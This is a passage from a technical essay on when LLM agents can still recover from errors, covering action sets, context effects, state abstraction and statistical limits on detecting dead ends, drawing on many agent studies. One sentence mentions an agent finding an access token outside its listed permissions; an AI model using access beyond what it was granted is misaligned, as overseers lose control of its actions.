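*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts each executed tool call as one action and leaves out the messages in which a planner and a verifier prepare the calls. On 200 function-calling tasks, GPT-5.4 agents with an unchecked plan succeeded in 94% of runs, but only 47% of runs had no invalid call. At least 47% of all runs therefore succeeded despite an invalid call, so such a call is a poor sign of a dead end. When a verifier checked the plan first, 94% of runs had no invalid call, but this figure does not count faulty steps that the verifier caught in the plan.

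### Agents that write their own tools

The action set can also grow during a run. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes a coding agent instructed to consider after each step whether to write a new tool. In *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026), the action set includes the original tools, the tools created so far and requests to create more.

With a fixed set of actions, the goal can never become reachable again after a goal loss. This rule can fail when the agent can add to the set. Suppose an agent can read files and create tools but has no tool for editing. With its present tools alone, it cannot fix a bug, but it can after it writes an editing tool. The rule holds again if the analyst treats tools as part of the environment state and tool creation as an ordinary action, because the bug then counts as fixable from the start. But the analyst must then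 consider every program the agent might write, and the range of possible programs is as open-ended as the range of possible texts.

When an agent already has a shell, a new tool is often more a convenience than a way to do something new, because the agent could have run the same code as a command. The tool may still make success much more likely. New permissions, however, do let an agent do new things. A list of the PocketOS agent's permissions made at the start could easily have missed the access token it found.

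### Restricting the actions

A fixed tool list works well if each tool accepts only a narrow range of inputs. For some of its training tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses tools such as "list the hotels in this city" and allows solutions to use only tool calls and logical computation. When the tools were insufficient for a task, the system that generated the tasks added more, so the same task became possible when the list changed. One tool that accepts free text, such as a file editor, removes much of the restriction. Waghmare and Sufi note that even a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, may call a function that changes something. A list also leaves out routes nobody thought to include, such as asking a colleague for a copy.

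Another approach is to treat differently worded versions of an action as the same one. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this in a training method called Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization. The method lowercases each action, trims spaces, removes redundant punctuation and compares the result with the actions the environment currently allows. A match becomes the action's canonical form, and all unmatched actions become a single "invalid" action.

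Canonical forms make it possible to count the outcomes of each action. In an example from Li and colleagues, eight runs pass through the same state. Seven take one action, and six of those succeed. The eighth takes a different action and also succeeds. With the runs grouped by action, the single success can be discounted as weak evidence.

The method suits its two main test environments, a text-based household simulation and a simulated web shop. But in a Linux shell, "Backup" and "backup" can be two different files, and changing the punctuation can change which files a command deletes. No list covers every valid shell command, so the "invalid" group could contain both a command that deletes the last backup and one that restores the file from it. A model that merged them would assign both the same chance of leading to success.

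Both of these environments give the agent a list of admissible actions at every step, which an analyst can use as the action set. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, defines a state as irreversible if no sequence of admissible actions leads from it back to the starting conditions. With a finite list for each state, a search can in principle find every dead end. But the result depends on which actions the environment's designers put on the list, and an ordinary terminal does not provide such a list.

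The last common restriction is to sample the agent several times and keep only the actions it proposes. This tailors the set of actions to the agent and in practice removes the lucky command, but it also removes sensible actions that the agent rarely proposes. An action with a 1% chance of being proposed in each sample is missing from eight samples 92% of the time and from 320 samples 4% of the time.

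*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examines arithmetic problems with several families of solutions. Some families that a model had found early in training did not appear in 320 samples taken later. Training had made the model less likely to start on these solutions but had not damaged its ability to carry them out. An action set built from samples would omit such a route, even though the agent might complete it if someone supplied the first step.

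### One state, two answers

Each restriction produces different dead ends, so a claim that a run is recoverable has to name its action set, including the tools, the permissions and any limit on steps. A claim about the agent's own chances of recovering also has to give the sampling settings. People who leave these unstated can easily disagree. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tool ratings in the registry that accompanies Waghmare and Sufi's paper, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed, and only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the registry's. The differences came partly from assumptions about who could carry out a recovery. This was a single assisted review, so it does not show which ratings were right.

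One of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments produced a state that may or may not be a dead end, depending on which actions the agent is allowed. The registry's documented way to undo a Git commit, which is a saved version of a project, is a "soft reset". This moves the project's history back but leaves its files alone. Waghmare and Sufi tried it on a commit made during an unfinished merge of two lines of work, and it did not restore everything they had measured about the merge. If the goal is to return the repository to exactly that unfinished point, the state after the commit is a dead end for an agent whose only permitted way back is the soft reset, but not for an agent with a shell, because Git stores the details of a merge in ordinary files that the agent can rewrite.

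## Whose chances count when the agent's behaviour changes with its context?

Even with the tools, permissions and limits fixed, there are three ways to ask whether a run can still succeed from a given environment state. We can ask whether any policy could succeed, whether this model could succeed with a fresh context that contains only the task, or whether it could succeed with its current context. In a dead end, no policy can succeed, so the answer to all three is no. In other states, the answers can differ.

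In state A, a backup of the damaged file exists. Suppose the agent keeps its earlier probabilities (0.3 for restoring the file, 0.1 for deleting the backup and 0.6 for a useless step) only while its context is clean. After one useless step, its context contains a failed attempt, and the probabilities become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 from then on. Its chance of success is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5, so its chance from a clean context is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. The best policy still succeeds with probability 1.

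Clearing the context would help this agent, but it would harm one whose context holds the only copy of a recovery code.

| Situation | Any policy | This model, fresh context | This model, current context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup exists, context contains a failed attempt | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Code needed, context contains the only copy | 1 | Almost 0 | High |
| No backup and no permitted way to recreate the file | 0 | 0 | 0 |

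The answer to the middle question also depends on what counts as a fresh context. It would be different if the context contained the task and a handover note about the code than if it contained only the task.

### The pair as a state

If the state is only A, this agent has no fixed policy, because it restores the file with probability 0.3 on one visit and 0.1 on the next. The formal repair is to use the pair of environment state and context described earlier, written (e, c). Let π(a | c) be the probability that the model takes action a in context c, and let U(c, a, o) be the rule by which the agent program builds the next context from the old one, the action and the observation o. The agent's chance of success V(e, c) is 1 if e is a goal state, and otherwise

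V(e, c) = Σ π(a | c) × T(e, a, e′) × O(o | a, e′) × V(e′, U(c, a, o)),

where the sum runs over all actions, next environment states and observations, and O(o | a, e′) is the chance of observing o. As with P∗, the correct answer is the smallest solution. The policy is now a fixed function of the state, because the state includes everything the model reads.

The answers to the three questions are P∗(e), V(e, c₀) and V(e, c), where c₀ is the fresh context. P∗(e) is at least as large as each of the other two, and either of those can be larger than the other.

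### One database, two messages

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) show in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that both the agent's context and the state of its environment matter. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which an agent carries out requests by writing code. In 65 tasks, they froze a run at its first successful change to the app data. They then independently varied whether the agent's context reported that the change had succeeded or failed and whether the database contained the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each combination, for 1,040 continuations in all.

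| Message in the context | Success rate if the change is absent | Success rate if the change is present |
|---|---|---|
| "Succeeded" | 28% | 49% |
| "Failed" | 45% | 38% |

The environment state, here the database, is the same within each column, and the message is the same within each row. Neither alone is enough to predict the success rate. The researchers later tried six more models, and the effect of the message clearly depended on the database in six of the eight models tested. GPT-4o-mini, one of the two exceptions, repeated the original request in over half of its continuations, whatever the message and the database. Only the failure message stated outright that no data had changed, so the messages differed in more than whether they were true, and this may explain part of the result.

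A false message can lead an agent to do new damage. In 40 of the tasks, the change had added a row to the database. When the context wrongly reported a failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of continuations, compared with 4% when the context correctly reported success. If the row stands for a payment, a second payment may be hard to undo.

The researchers created these mismatches themselves, and none of the 72 successful changes in their original AppWorld runs had gone missing. But mismatches between record and world also arise without intervention. On AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills the slots of a plan, agents declared 1,074 runs finished. In 393 of these, the plan contained a wrong value that was confirmed as set in the agent's own record.

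Pakhomov and colleagues also used AgentCE-Bench to test whether editing the context helps. They took 319 states in which an agent had entered a wrong value, and measured the share of the next few slots that a model filled correctly. A note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, from 51% with an uninformative note. When they instead rewrote the record to show, falsely, that the agent had already entered the correct value, but left the wrong value in the plan, the share fell to 44%, from 50% with the original record. Both edits put the correct value in the context, but they also differed in position and apparent author, and 71% of continuations used up their 24 steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of truthfulness.

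### Do errors in the context cause more errors?

If a model completes each step correctly with an independent probability p, half of its runs get through ln 0.5 / ln p steps without an error, or about 69 steps for p = 0.99. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that p instead fell over the course of a task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They scored each addition relative to the model's previous total, so an inherited mistake did not count as a new one.

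Sinha and colleagues tested whether the length of the context or the errors in it lowered accuracy. They wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell, even in these models, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because of their training, or because the program removed the reasoning from earlier turns. For models that answered directly, removing the earlier turns also reduced the effect.

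Two papers from 2026 suggest that the problem persists but is selective. In *Pigeonholing*, earlier mistakes in the context reduced models' performance by 10% to 62%, averaged across subject areas, and more mistaken turns made models more susceptible. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports that a running counter went wrong in all 20 trials with added blocks of text and in none without them. The error rate on individual processing steps hardly changed, at 0.6% with the blocks and 0.8% without. One kind of block damaged the counter more than another, longer kind, so length alone does not explain the effect.

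Agents that repeat a command that has just failed are an important case for recovery. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models became more likely to repeat a failed tool call when the context recorded the failure. An error message that quoted the call roughly doubled the probability of repeating it. A follow-up study, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), suggests that such tests mostly measure how often models repeat actions they would not have chosen themselves. When the model was likely to make the failed move anyway, recording the failure made a repeat less likely, though still common. The artificial histories of Sinha and colleagues may have the same limitation.

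*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) directly compares a fresh context with the current one. After a failed programming attempt, models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did better when they started again without seeing their failed program. Seeing it lowered the success rate by 6.1 percentage points, while seeing correct solutions to other tasks did not lower it. The difference largely disappeared for a model with 7 billion parameters.

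### Replacing one earlier reply

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, asked which parts of a context matter. They took 237 finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece and the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages unchanged and had the model answer them again.

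In 64% of these conversations, replacing a single reply improved the result at least once. Of the 157 conversations that could only pass or fail, 48% had at least one replacement that turned failure into success. These figures exaggerate the effect, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and a failed conversation may succeed on a second try even with the same reply. So they replayed 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, without changing the reply. Compared with these replays, replacing a reply raised the average score by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Out of 219 replacements, 57 improved the score, 35 lowered it and 127 made no difference.

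Replacing all the earlier replies at once also had mixed effects. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, it raised the average score by only 0.027. It turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures, though some of these outcomes would have changed on any rerun. Scores rose by 0.22 on function-calling tasks and fell by 0.13 on coding tasks. A replay also cannot show whether a real user would have responded differently to the changed replies.

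### Why almost no pair recurs

The price of using pairs, as with full histories, is that almost none occurs twice, because runs that start alike soon drift apart.

Abichandani and colleagues provide a measure of how far runs from a shared history drift apart. They compare the actions of two runs at each step and assign a distance d of 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The divergence of a history is the expected value of

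d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. If the divergence U is below 0.25, they prove, some group of equivalent actions has a probability of at least 1 − 2U at the next step. A divergence of 0.1 would therefore guarantee that the agent does essentially the same thing at least 80% of the time.

The researchers ran a Qwen-2.5-7B agent eight times on each test task at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. The divergence was 0.672 on the benchmark ToolSandbox and 0.873 on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, so the guarantee does not apply to either. Even at temperature 0, tool replies, simulated users' replies and small hardware rounding errors can differ between runs. The runs shared only the start of each task, so the scores do not show how far continuations from a later point would diverge.

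Low divergence does not indicate recoverability. An agent that deleted the only backup in the same way in every run would have a divergence of 0. When Abichandani and colleagues trained agents to lower their divergence, average progress on one task fell from 0.375 to 0.125 because the agent failed more consistently.

As with histories, the analyst can therefore estimate V either by grouping pairs that differ, which can bias the estimates, or by saving a pair and sampling continuations from it, as Pakhomov and colleagues did.

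### What the pair leaves out

The formula for V assumes that each new context depends only on the old context, the latest action and the latest observation. Many agent programs instead keep a complete log and build each context from it. A new summary can then restore a detail that the previous context lacked, so the state must also include the log.

V also depends on the program's rules for building contexts. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) revised these rules in an open-source agent program but kept the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After two rounds of revision, the agent solved 72% of the 113 software tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, up from 65%. An estimate of V made before the revision might therefore be wrong afterwards, even for the same model and environment.

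Memory kept between runs causes a similar problem. If an agent saves notes on Monday and reads them on Tuesday, the notes belong in the environment state. An analyst can include them if they are in a file on the agent's machine, but perhaps not if they are in an account run by the agent's provider. Wang notes that a hosted agent with hidden memory may answer the same request with different probabilities at different times. The agent's chances of success can then change while the pair looks the same to the customer.

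Even careful checkpoints can miss part of a run's state. Pakhomov and colleagues restored the database and the text of each AppWorld run, but not the variables in the original agent's Python session. Every continuation therefore started with an empty session, so the experiment could not show how the uninterrupted run would have gone.

A model update changes the policy π itself. The analyst can add the model's version to the state, but this works only if the provider announces every change. Even then, results from the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

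### Expected recovery regret

V gives an agent's chance of success but not how much better another agent could have done. *Recoverability Has a Law* proposes a measure of this gap. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, study agents whose tools sometimes time out, return malformed data or change their format. Each step that ends in an unresolved tool failure adds 1 to the agent's loss, and each step also adds a small cost for the tokens used. Later losses count for less: L(π) is the expected total when a loss at step t has the weight γᵗ, with γ = 0.9. Expected recovery regret is

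ERR(π) = L(π) − L(π∗),

where π∗ is the best possible recovery policy under the same disturbances.

Nobody knows π∗ for a real system, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu derive an estimate from quantities they can observe. They define an efficiency score, ES = RR/(1 + 0.5C), where RR is the share of runs that succeed and C is the token cost on a scale from 0 to 1. Their proposed law is

ERR ≈ (1 − ES)/(1 − γ).

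An agent with no recovery method had an efficiency score of 0.312. The law predicts a regret of 6.88 for that score, and the observed regret was 7.17. For the best recovery method, which scored 0.814, the law predicts 1.86, and the observed regret was 1.87.

This close fit is hard to interpret. To calculate the observed regret, the researchers used the best policy they had tested in place of π∗. That policy's regret must then be 0, but the lowest average they report is 1.87. Unless different policies were best in different settings, the reported values do not match the definition.

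The law also assumes that the disturbances are stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same chance of each kind of failure. The history effects described above do not directly violate this assumption, because they change the agent and not the tools. But they make an average less informative about a particular run. In the AppWorld experiment, the same models with the same database succeeded in 28% or 45% of continuations, depending on one message, and a single efficiency score cannot describe both cases. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu say that memory in the context can make the law unreliable over long periods. On three live web services whose behaviour changed over time, the law slightly underestimated regret.

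Discounting is a more serious problem for detecting dead ends, and the medical definition of dead ends works only without it. With γ = 0.9, one brief tool failure at the first step counts about twenty times as much as a dead end entered at step 50 that makes every later step fail. A γ closer to 1 would give late failures more weight, but the researchers found that the law became less accurate when γ was 0.95 or above and token costs had a high weight.

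In a dead end, the definition and the estimate of regret give opposite results. Every policy fails from there, so the best policy does no better than the agent and the true regret is 0, apart from anything the best policy saves by giving up sooner. But the agent's success rate is also 0, so its efficiency score is 0 and the law gives a regret of 10, the highest possible value. A regret near 0 under the definition could therefore mean that the agent recovers well or that no agent could recover, and an estimate of 10 could mean that the agent is incompetent or that the state is a dead end. The analyst needs to know P∗(e) to distinguish these cases.

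## What must a simplified state keep for dead ends to stay visible?

Almost no state occurs twice, whether the analyst defines a state as a full history or as a pair of environment state and context. To count what happens after a state, the analyst therefore needs a state abstraction, a function φ that maps many detailed states to one simplified state. To keep dead ends visible, φ must never map a dead end and a state that is not a dead end to the same simplified state. Two simplified states would be enough, one for all dead ends and one for everything else, but the analyst would already have to know which states are dead ends to build that abstraction. Researchers have therefore looked for other conditions that keep dead ends separate from other states.

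### What five kinds of abstraction preserve

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts abstractions into five kinds by what two states must have in common to share a simplified state. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarizes what each kind preserves. To apply this list to reachability, suppose entering the goal earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and there is no discounting. Then the action value Q∗(s, a) is the highest achievable chance of reaching the goal after taking action a in state s, and P∗(s) is the largest of these values over all actions in s.

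| What merged states must share | Symbol | Can a dead end share a simplified state with a recoverable one? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and transition probabilities to each simplified state | φ_model | No |
| Action values under every policy | φ_Qπ | No |
| Action values under the best policy | φ_Q∗ | No |
| The best action and its value | φ_a∗ | No |
| The best action only | φ_π∗ | Yes |

The first four kinds all preserve P∗, the value of the best action. P∗ is zero in a dead end and positive in every other state, so these kinds never merge a dead end with a state that isn't one.

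The last kind, φ_π∗, fails in the damaged-file example. In state A, a backup exists, and the best action is to restore the file. In state B, no copy exists, so every action has value 0 and restoring is tied for best. Because the two states share a best action, φ_π∗ may merge them. An agent loses nothing by trying to restore the file in both, but an analyst can no longer see that B is a dead end.

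Preserving the best action and its value is enough to keep dead ends visible, but it can hide which actions lead to them. In a variant of A where the system blocks deletion, restoring is still the best action and still has value 1. φ_a∗ may therefore merge the variant with A, even though trying to delete the backup leads to a dead end only in A.

The less a simplified state must preserve, the smaller the model can be. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world in which each state consists of a colour, a counter and two coordinates. The counter affects nothing that matters, so φ_Q∗ drops it. The colour affects only the reward for an action that is never the best, so φ_a∗ also drops the colour. φ_π∗ keeps only one coordinate, and planning with that coordinate alone produces a suboptimal policy in the full world.

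The smaller abstractions are also harder to find. To build φ_Q∗ or φ_a∗, the analyst must first compute the best values in the detailed model, and those values would already reveal every dead end. Building φ_model requires only the transitions and rewards.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) instead accepts a shortened history if a fixed agent succeeds about as often with it as with the full one. This is a sensible test for saving text, but an agent in a dead end fails with either history, so leaving out the fact that the backup is gone may not lower the success rate.

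### Bisimulation

Researchers also call the φ_model condition bisimulation. Two states s₁ and s₂ are bisimilar if they agree on whether the goal has been reached and if, for every action a and every group G of equivalent states,

Σ T(s₁, a, s′) = Σ T(s₂, a, s′),

where both sums run over the states s′ in G. In other words, the same action must have the same chance of leading to each group from both states.

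The definition refers to the groups it is meant to produce, so an algorithm finds them by repeated splitting. In the file example, it starts with the goal in one group and A and B in another. Restoring leads to the goal with probability 1 from A and 0 from B, so the algorithm separates A and B and stops. Two versions of A that differ only in a timestamp would stay together if no action's result depended on the timestamp. In a grid world from *Transfer with Model Features in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), only the column affects future rewards, so each column becomes a single state.

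Bisimilar states have the same reachability properties. Finkbeiner's lecture course *Verification* presents the theorem that two states of a finite graph are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of computation tree logic. One such formula is true of a state exactly when some path from it leads to the goal. *Simulation Quotienting* (Katoen, 2009) uses the term "strong preservation" when both positive and negative results carry over from a small model to the large one.

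A looser version of the definition ignores action names. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, require only that each choice in one state has a choice in the other with the same effect. A state with the backup in one folder may be equivalent to a state with the backup in another, because a suitable restore command exists in each. P∗ is the same in both, but a particular agent's chances may differ greatly, since it might look in only one folder.

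Exact bisimulation rarely simplifies a messy environment much. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstractions offer no savings where no two situations are exactly alike. Approximate bisimulation merges states whose transition probabilities differ by at most a tolerance η. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*, give a limit on how much reward a planner can lose by using such a model. If rewards match exactly, the loss over h steps is at most

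h(h + 1) × η × (number of simplified states) × (largest reward in one step).

With 20 steps, 10 simplified states, a tolerance of 0.01 and a largest reward of 1, the limit is 42. This is uninformative because a run that ends at the goal can earn only 1. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would require a tolerance of about 0.00002.

Even a small tolerance can hide a dead end. With a tolerance of 0.01, an analyst can merge a dead end with a state where each attempt to restore the file has a 1% chance of working. An agent that can make 300 attempts restores the file from the second state about 95% of the time.

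### Models that err in only one direction

A simplified model can be useful without being exact if the analyst knows what kind of errors it makes. Suppose the model contains every real transition, so that whenever s can lead to s′, φ(s) can lead to φ(s′). Every real path to the goal then has a counterpart in the model, so if the model has no path from φ(s) to the goal, s is a real dead end.

The reverse does not hold, because merging states can hide a real dead end. Chadha and Viswanathan build such models by giving each simplified state the transitions of all its members. If A and B become a single state M, then M inherits the restore action from A, and the model shows a route to the goal that does not exist from B. Merging all the non-goal states into one would prevent false alarms about dead ends, but it would also hide almost all the real ones.

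Likewise, the best chance of success from M in such a model is an upper bound on P∗ for every member of M.

Chadha and Viswanathan also describe how to refine a model that is too coarse. Their procedure finds behavior in the small model that violates a requirement, then checks whether the original system can behave that way. If it can't, the procedure splits the states responsible. An analyst looking for dead ends could take the apparent route from M, find that it fails from B, and split M into A and B. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2017), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for POMDPs*, extend the method to hidden states, for requirements that cover a limited number of steps. All of these checks require a description of the original system.

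A model that contains only observed transitions and doesn't merge different states can instead make a recoverable state look like a dead end. Any route in the model has a positive chance of working, because each step has happened at least once from exactly that state. But a missing route is only weak evidence that the agent can't recover. If no recorded run tried the restore command in A, then A looks like a dead end even if the command would have worked.

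### Dead ends in classical planning

Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, detects dead ends using models that contain every transition. A planning task describes a state as a set of facts, and each action has preconditions, facts it adds and facts it deletes. A heuristic estimates the remaining distance to the goal and may return infinity to signal a dead end.

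One common simplification ignores delete lists, so a fact that becomes true stays true. This never makes a task harder, so if the simplified task is unsolvable, the original is too, as *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) explains. In state B, the restore action needs the fact "backup exists". If no action adds that fact and no other action repairs the file, the planner identifies B as a dead end.

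This test misses other dead ends. Suppose an agent must carry out two protected operations that each use up a one-time code, and it has only one code left. If deletions are ignored, the code is still available after the first operation, so the task looks solvable. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* calls such a state an unrecognized dead end and measures how many further unrecognized dead ends a search can pass through from there. It also describes tasks in which some actions are irreversible but no state is a dead end.

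Planners can also drop facts altogether. A task with 30 independent true-or-false facts has about a billion states. A model that keeps only "backup exists" and "file correct" has four, and B is still a dead end in it. *Implicit Abstraction Heuristics* (2014) describes a more flexible method, merge-and-shrink, which combines such small models step by step and merges states to limit the size. *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models* (2024) cites a version that Hoffmann, Kissmann and Torralba tailored to detecting unsolvable tasks, which requires knowing only whether the goal can be reached, not how far away it is.

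Some dead-end detectors lack the one-sided guarantee. The planner in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) uses a heuristic that solves parts of the task with an incomplete algorithm, so it may return infinity for a state from which the goal is reachable. Because such errors are rare, the planner ignores states with infinite values during its search. But if every state left to explore has an infinite value, it runs a sound test before reporting that the task is unsolvable. If the test doesn't confirm that these states are all dead ends, the planner starts again with a heuristic whose infinite values are reliable.

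All these guarantees cover only the actions in the planner's model, so B may not be a dead end for an agent that also has a shell.

### Merging A and B in recorded runs

A model built from traces usually lacks transitions that no recorded run took and merges different states that look the same in the traces.

Suppose 100 runs reach a point where the agent has noticed the damaged file but has not looked for a backup. Of these, 60 are in A and 40 are in B, but the traces look alike, so the analyst records all 100 as state M. The agent succeeds with probability 0.75 from A and never from B, so the expected success rate from M is 45%. This figure understates the chance of success from A and makes B look recoverable.

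Estimating probabilities from single steps is even more misleading. On average, 18 runs restore the file at the next step, 6 delete the backup and move from A to B, and 36 stay in A. The 40 runs already in B stay there, so the analyst sees 18 runs reach the goal and 82 remain in M. A Markov chain with these probabilities predicts that 1 − 0.82²⁰, or about 98%, of runs succeed within 20 steps, but the true figure is still about 45%.

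The prediction is wrong because the chain gives every run still in M the same 18% chance of success at each step, but the remaining runs are increasingly in B. If no run gives up early, only about 8% of the remaining runs are in A after five steps, and the chance of success at the next step is about 2%. How long a run has been in M helps predict what happens next, so M does not have the Markov property.

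Starre and colleagues explain that, in general, a merged state's transition probabilities are weighted averages of its members' probabilities. When someone estimates them from runs, the weights depend on how often the agent visited each member. A more careful agent might reach A in 90 runs and B in 10. Even if its chances of success from each state were the same as before, M's estimated success rate would still change, to 67.5%.

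Starre and colleagues also prove that merging states can make observations depend on one another. A run that has deleted its backup may pass through the merged state M another 20 times and fail to restore each time, but these failures are not independent, because they all have the same cause. An accurate model can still be learned despite this dependence, provided that the merged states have similar transition probabilities. A and B don't meet this condition, because restoring succeeds with probability 1 in one and 0 in the other.

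| Model | No route to the goal in the model | A route to the goal in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bisimulation of the full system | Real dead end | Real route |
| Every real transition, with different states merged | Real dead end | May not exist |
| Only observed transitions, with states kept apart | May be an untried route | Real route |
| Only observed transitions, with different states merged | May be an untried route | May not exist |

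Splitting states more finely removes false routes but creates false dead ends. If the analyst divides the 60 runs in A into 30 groups of two by some irrelevant detail, each group has a 1 in 16 chance of containing no success, so about two of the 30 will look like dead ends.

### Why zero is hard to learn

Seeing only failures from a state never shows that the chance of success is zero. If each independent trial succeeds with probability p, then n trials all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

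p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n, so it shrinks with more attempts but never reaches zero. It also applies only to the agent that made the attempts, not to every policy.

Checking many transitions at once takes more trials for each one. One approach to statistical model checking, which estimates a system's properties from simulated runs, is to estimate every transition probability. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) calls the statistical methods of existing tools that do this "quite naive". *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) divides the permitted chance of error among the relevant transitions.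 If 1,000 transitions share a 5% chance of error equally, each gets 0.005%. Putting an upper bound of 1% on a transition's probability then takes about 985 failures, compared with 299 for a single transition tested alone.

### Why samples alone are not enough

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that, when the objective is to eventually reach a goal, no learning method can guarantee a nearly optimal policy within a number of samples chosen without knowing the transition probabilities. Their argument uses two small MDPs. In each, an agent starts in state g and has two actions. One action moves it to the goal h with probability p, and the other moves it to a dead end q with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays in g. The two MDPs differ only in which action can reach the goal and which can reach the dead end.

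For example, an agent trying to restore a file might be on either of two machines, where two repair commands usually do nothing. On one machine, the first command occasionally restores the file and the second occasionally deletes the last backup, while on the other machine the effects are reversed. Repeating the command that can restore the file succeeds with probability 1, and repeating the other never succeeds. Until a command does something, the agent can only guess which machine it is on.

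The chance of seeing anything happen in N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. However large N is, there is some p small enough to make this chance negligible. Yang and colleagues show that to find a nearly optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ in both MDPs, a learner needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05, that is about 230 samples if p is 0.01, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Without knowing p, the learner cannot tell when it has enough. In experiments with existing learning algorithms, Yang and colleagues lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and found that the number of samples needed rose steeply.

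Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently prove a similar result in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* for the objective of never entering an unsafe state, and note that their proof can be modified to cover reachability. They trace the problem to a lack of robustness, meaning that a tiny change in a transition probability can completely change the answer. Suppose the only useful action in a state reaches the goal with probability 0.001 and otherwise changes nothing. An agent that can repeat it forever succeeds with certainty, so P∗ is 1. If that probability is 0 instead, P∗ is 0 and the state is a dead end. An estimate accurate to within 0.001 cannot distinguish these cases.

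A step limit removes this sudden jump. Within 20 steps, the action with probability 0.001 succeeds only about 2% of the time. Yang and colleagues prove that objectives that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps are learnable to any chosen accuracy. But the number of samples needed may grow with the number of states and actions, both of which are enormous for a language-model agent, and merging states can invalidate the guarantee. A chance of success smaller than the chosen accuracy also still can't be distinguished from zero.

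Another solution is to know a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. If every possible result of an action has a probability of at least 0.01, 299 trials of the action in the same state leave less than a 5% chance of having missed any particular result. After enough trials of every action in a group of states, the analyst can conclude that the group has no exit. Ashok and colleagues use such a bound to estimate reachability without a step limit. Their algorithm often gives reasonably precise results within minutes, whereas an earlier method could take longer than the age of the universe for a chain with 12 states.

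Such a bound is available for some systems, like chemical reactions with known rates. Alur and colleagues mention that learning is also possible if we know which transitions have nonzero probability. But those transitions alone determine which states are dead ends, so assuming we know them assumes the answer we are looking for.

In a deterministic environment like the one Wang assumes, every possible transition has probability 1, so trying each action once in each state would show where it leads. But an agent that can write any text has far more possible actions in each state than anyone could try.

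## Can a small Markov chain be fitted to recorded runs?

Nobody can try every action in every state, but agent developers already have large collections of traces, and several research groups have fitted small models to them. The simplest is a Markov chain with a handful of states. Such a chain is easy to fit, but it is harder to ensure that a dead end in the environment is also a dead end in the chain.

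### From traces to a chain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, a program that turns a collection of traces into a Markov chain with two final states, success and failure. A company that knows only its refund agent's overall success rate can't tell how the agent would do with a larger step limit or an extra search tool. A fitted chain lets the company estimate this without another full round of tests.

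The program first represents each step of a trace as a list of numbers, called features, which record details such as the tool type, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. It then groups steps with similar features into clusters, choosing the number of clusters that separates the steps most cleanly. Each cluster becomes one state of the chain, with a label such as "plan", "tool call", "retry" or "wait".

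Next, the program counts how often each label follows each other label, and how often a run ends in success or failure straight after it. Let cᵢⱼ be the number of times j followed i, cᵢ the total number of counted transitions out of i, and m the number of labels. The estimated probability of going from i to j is

(cᵢⱼ + α)/(cᵢ + α(m + 2)).

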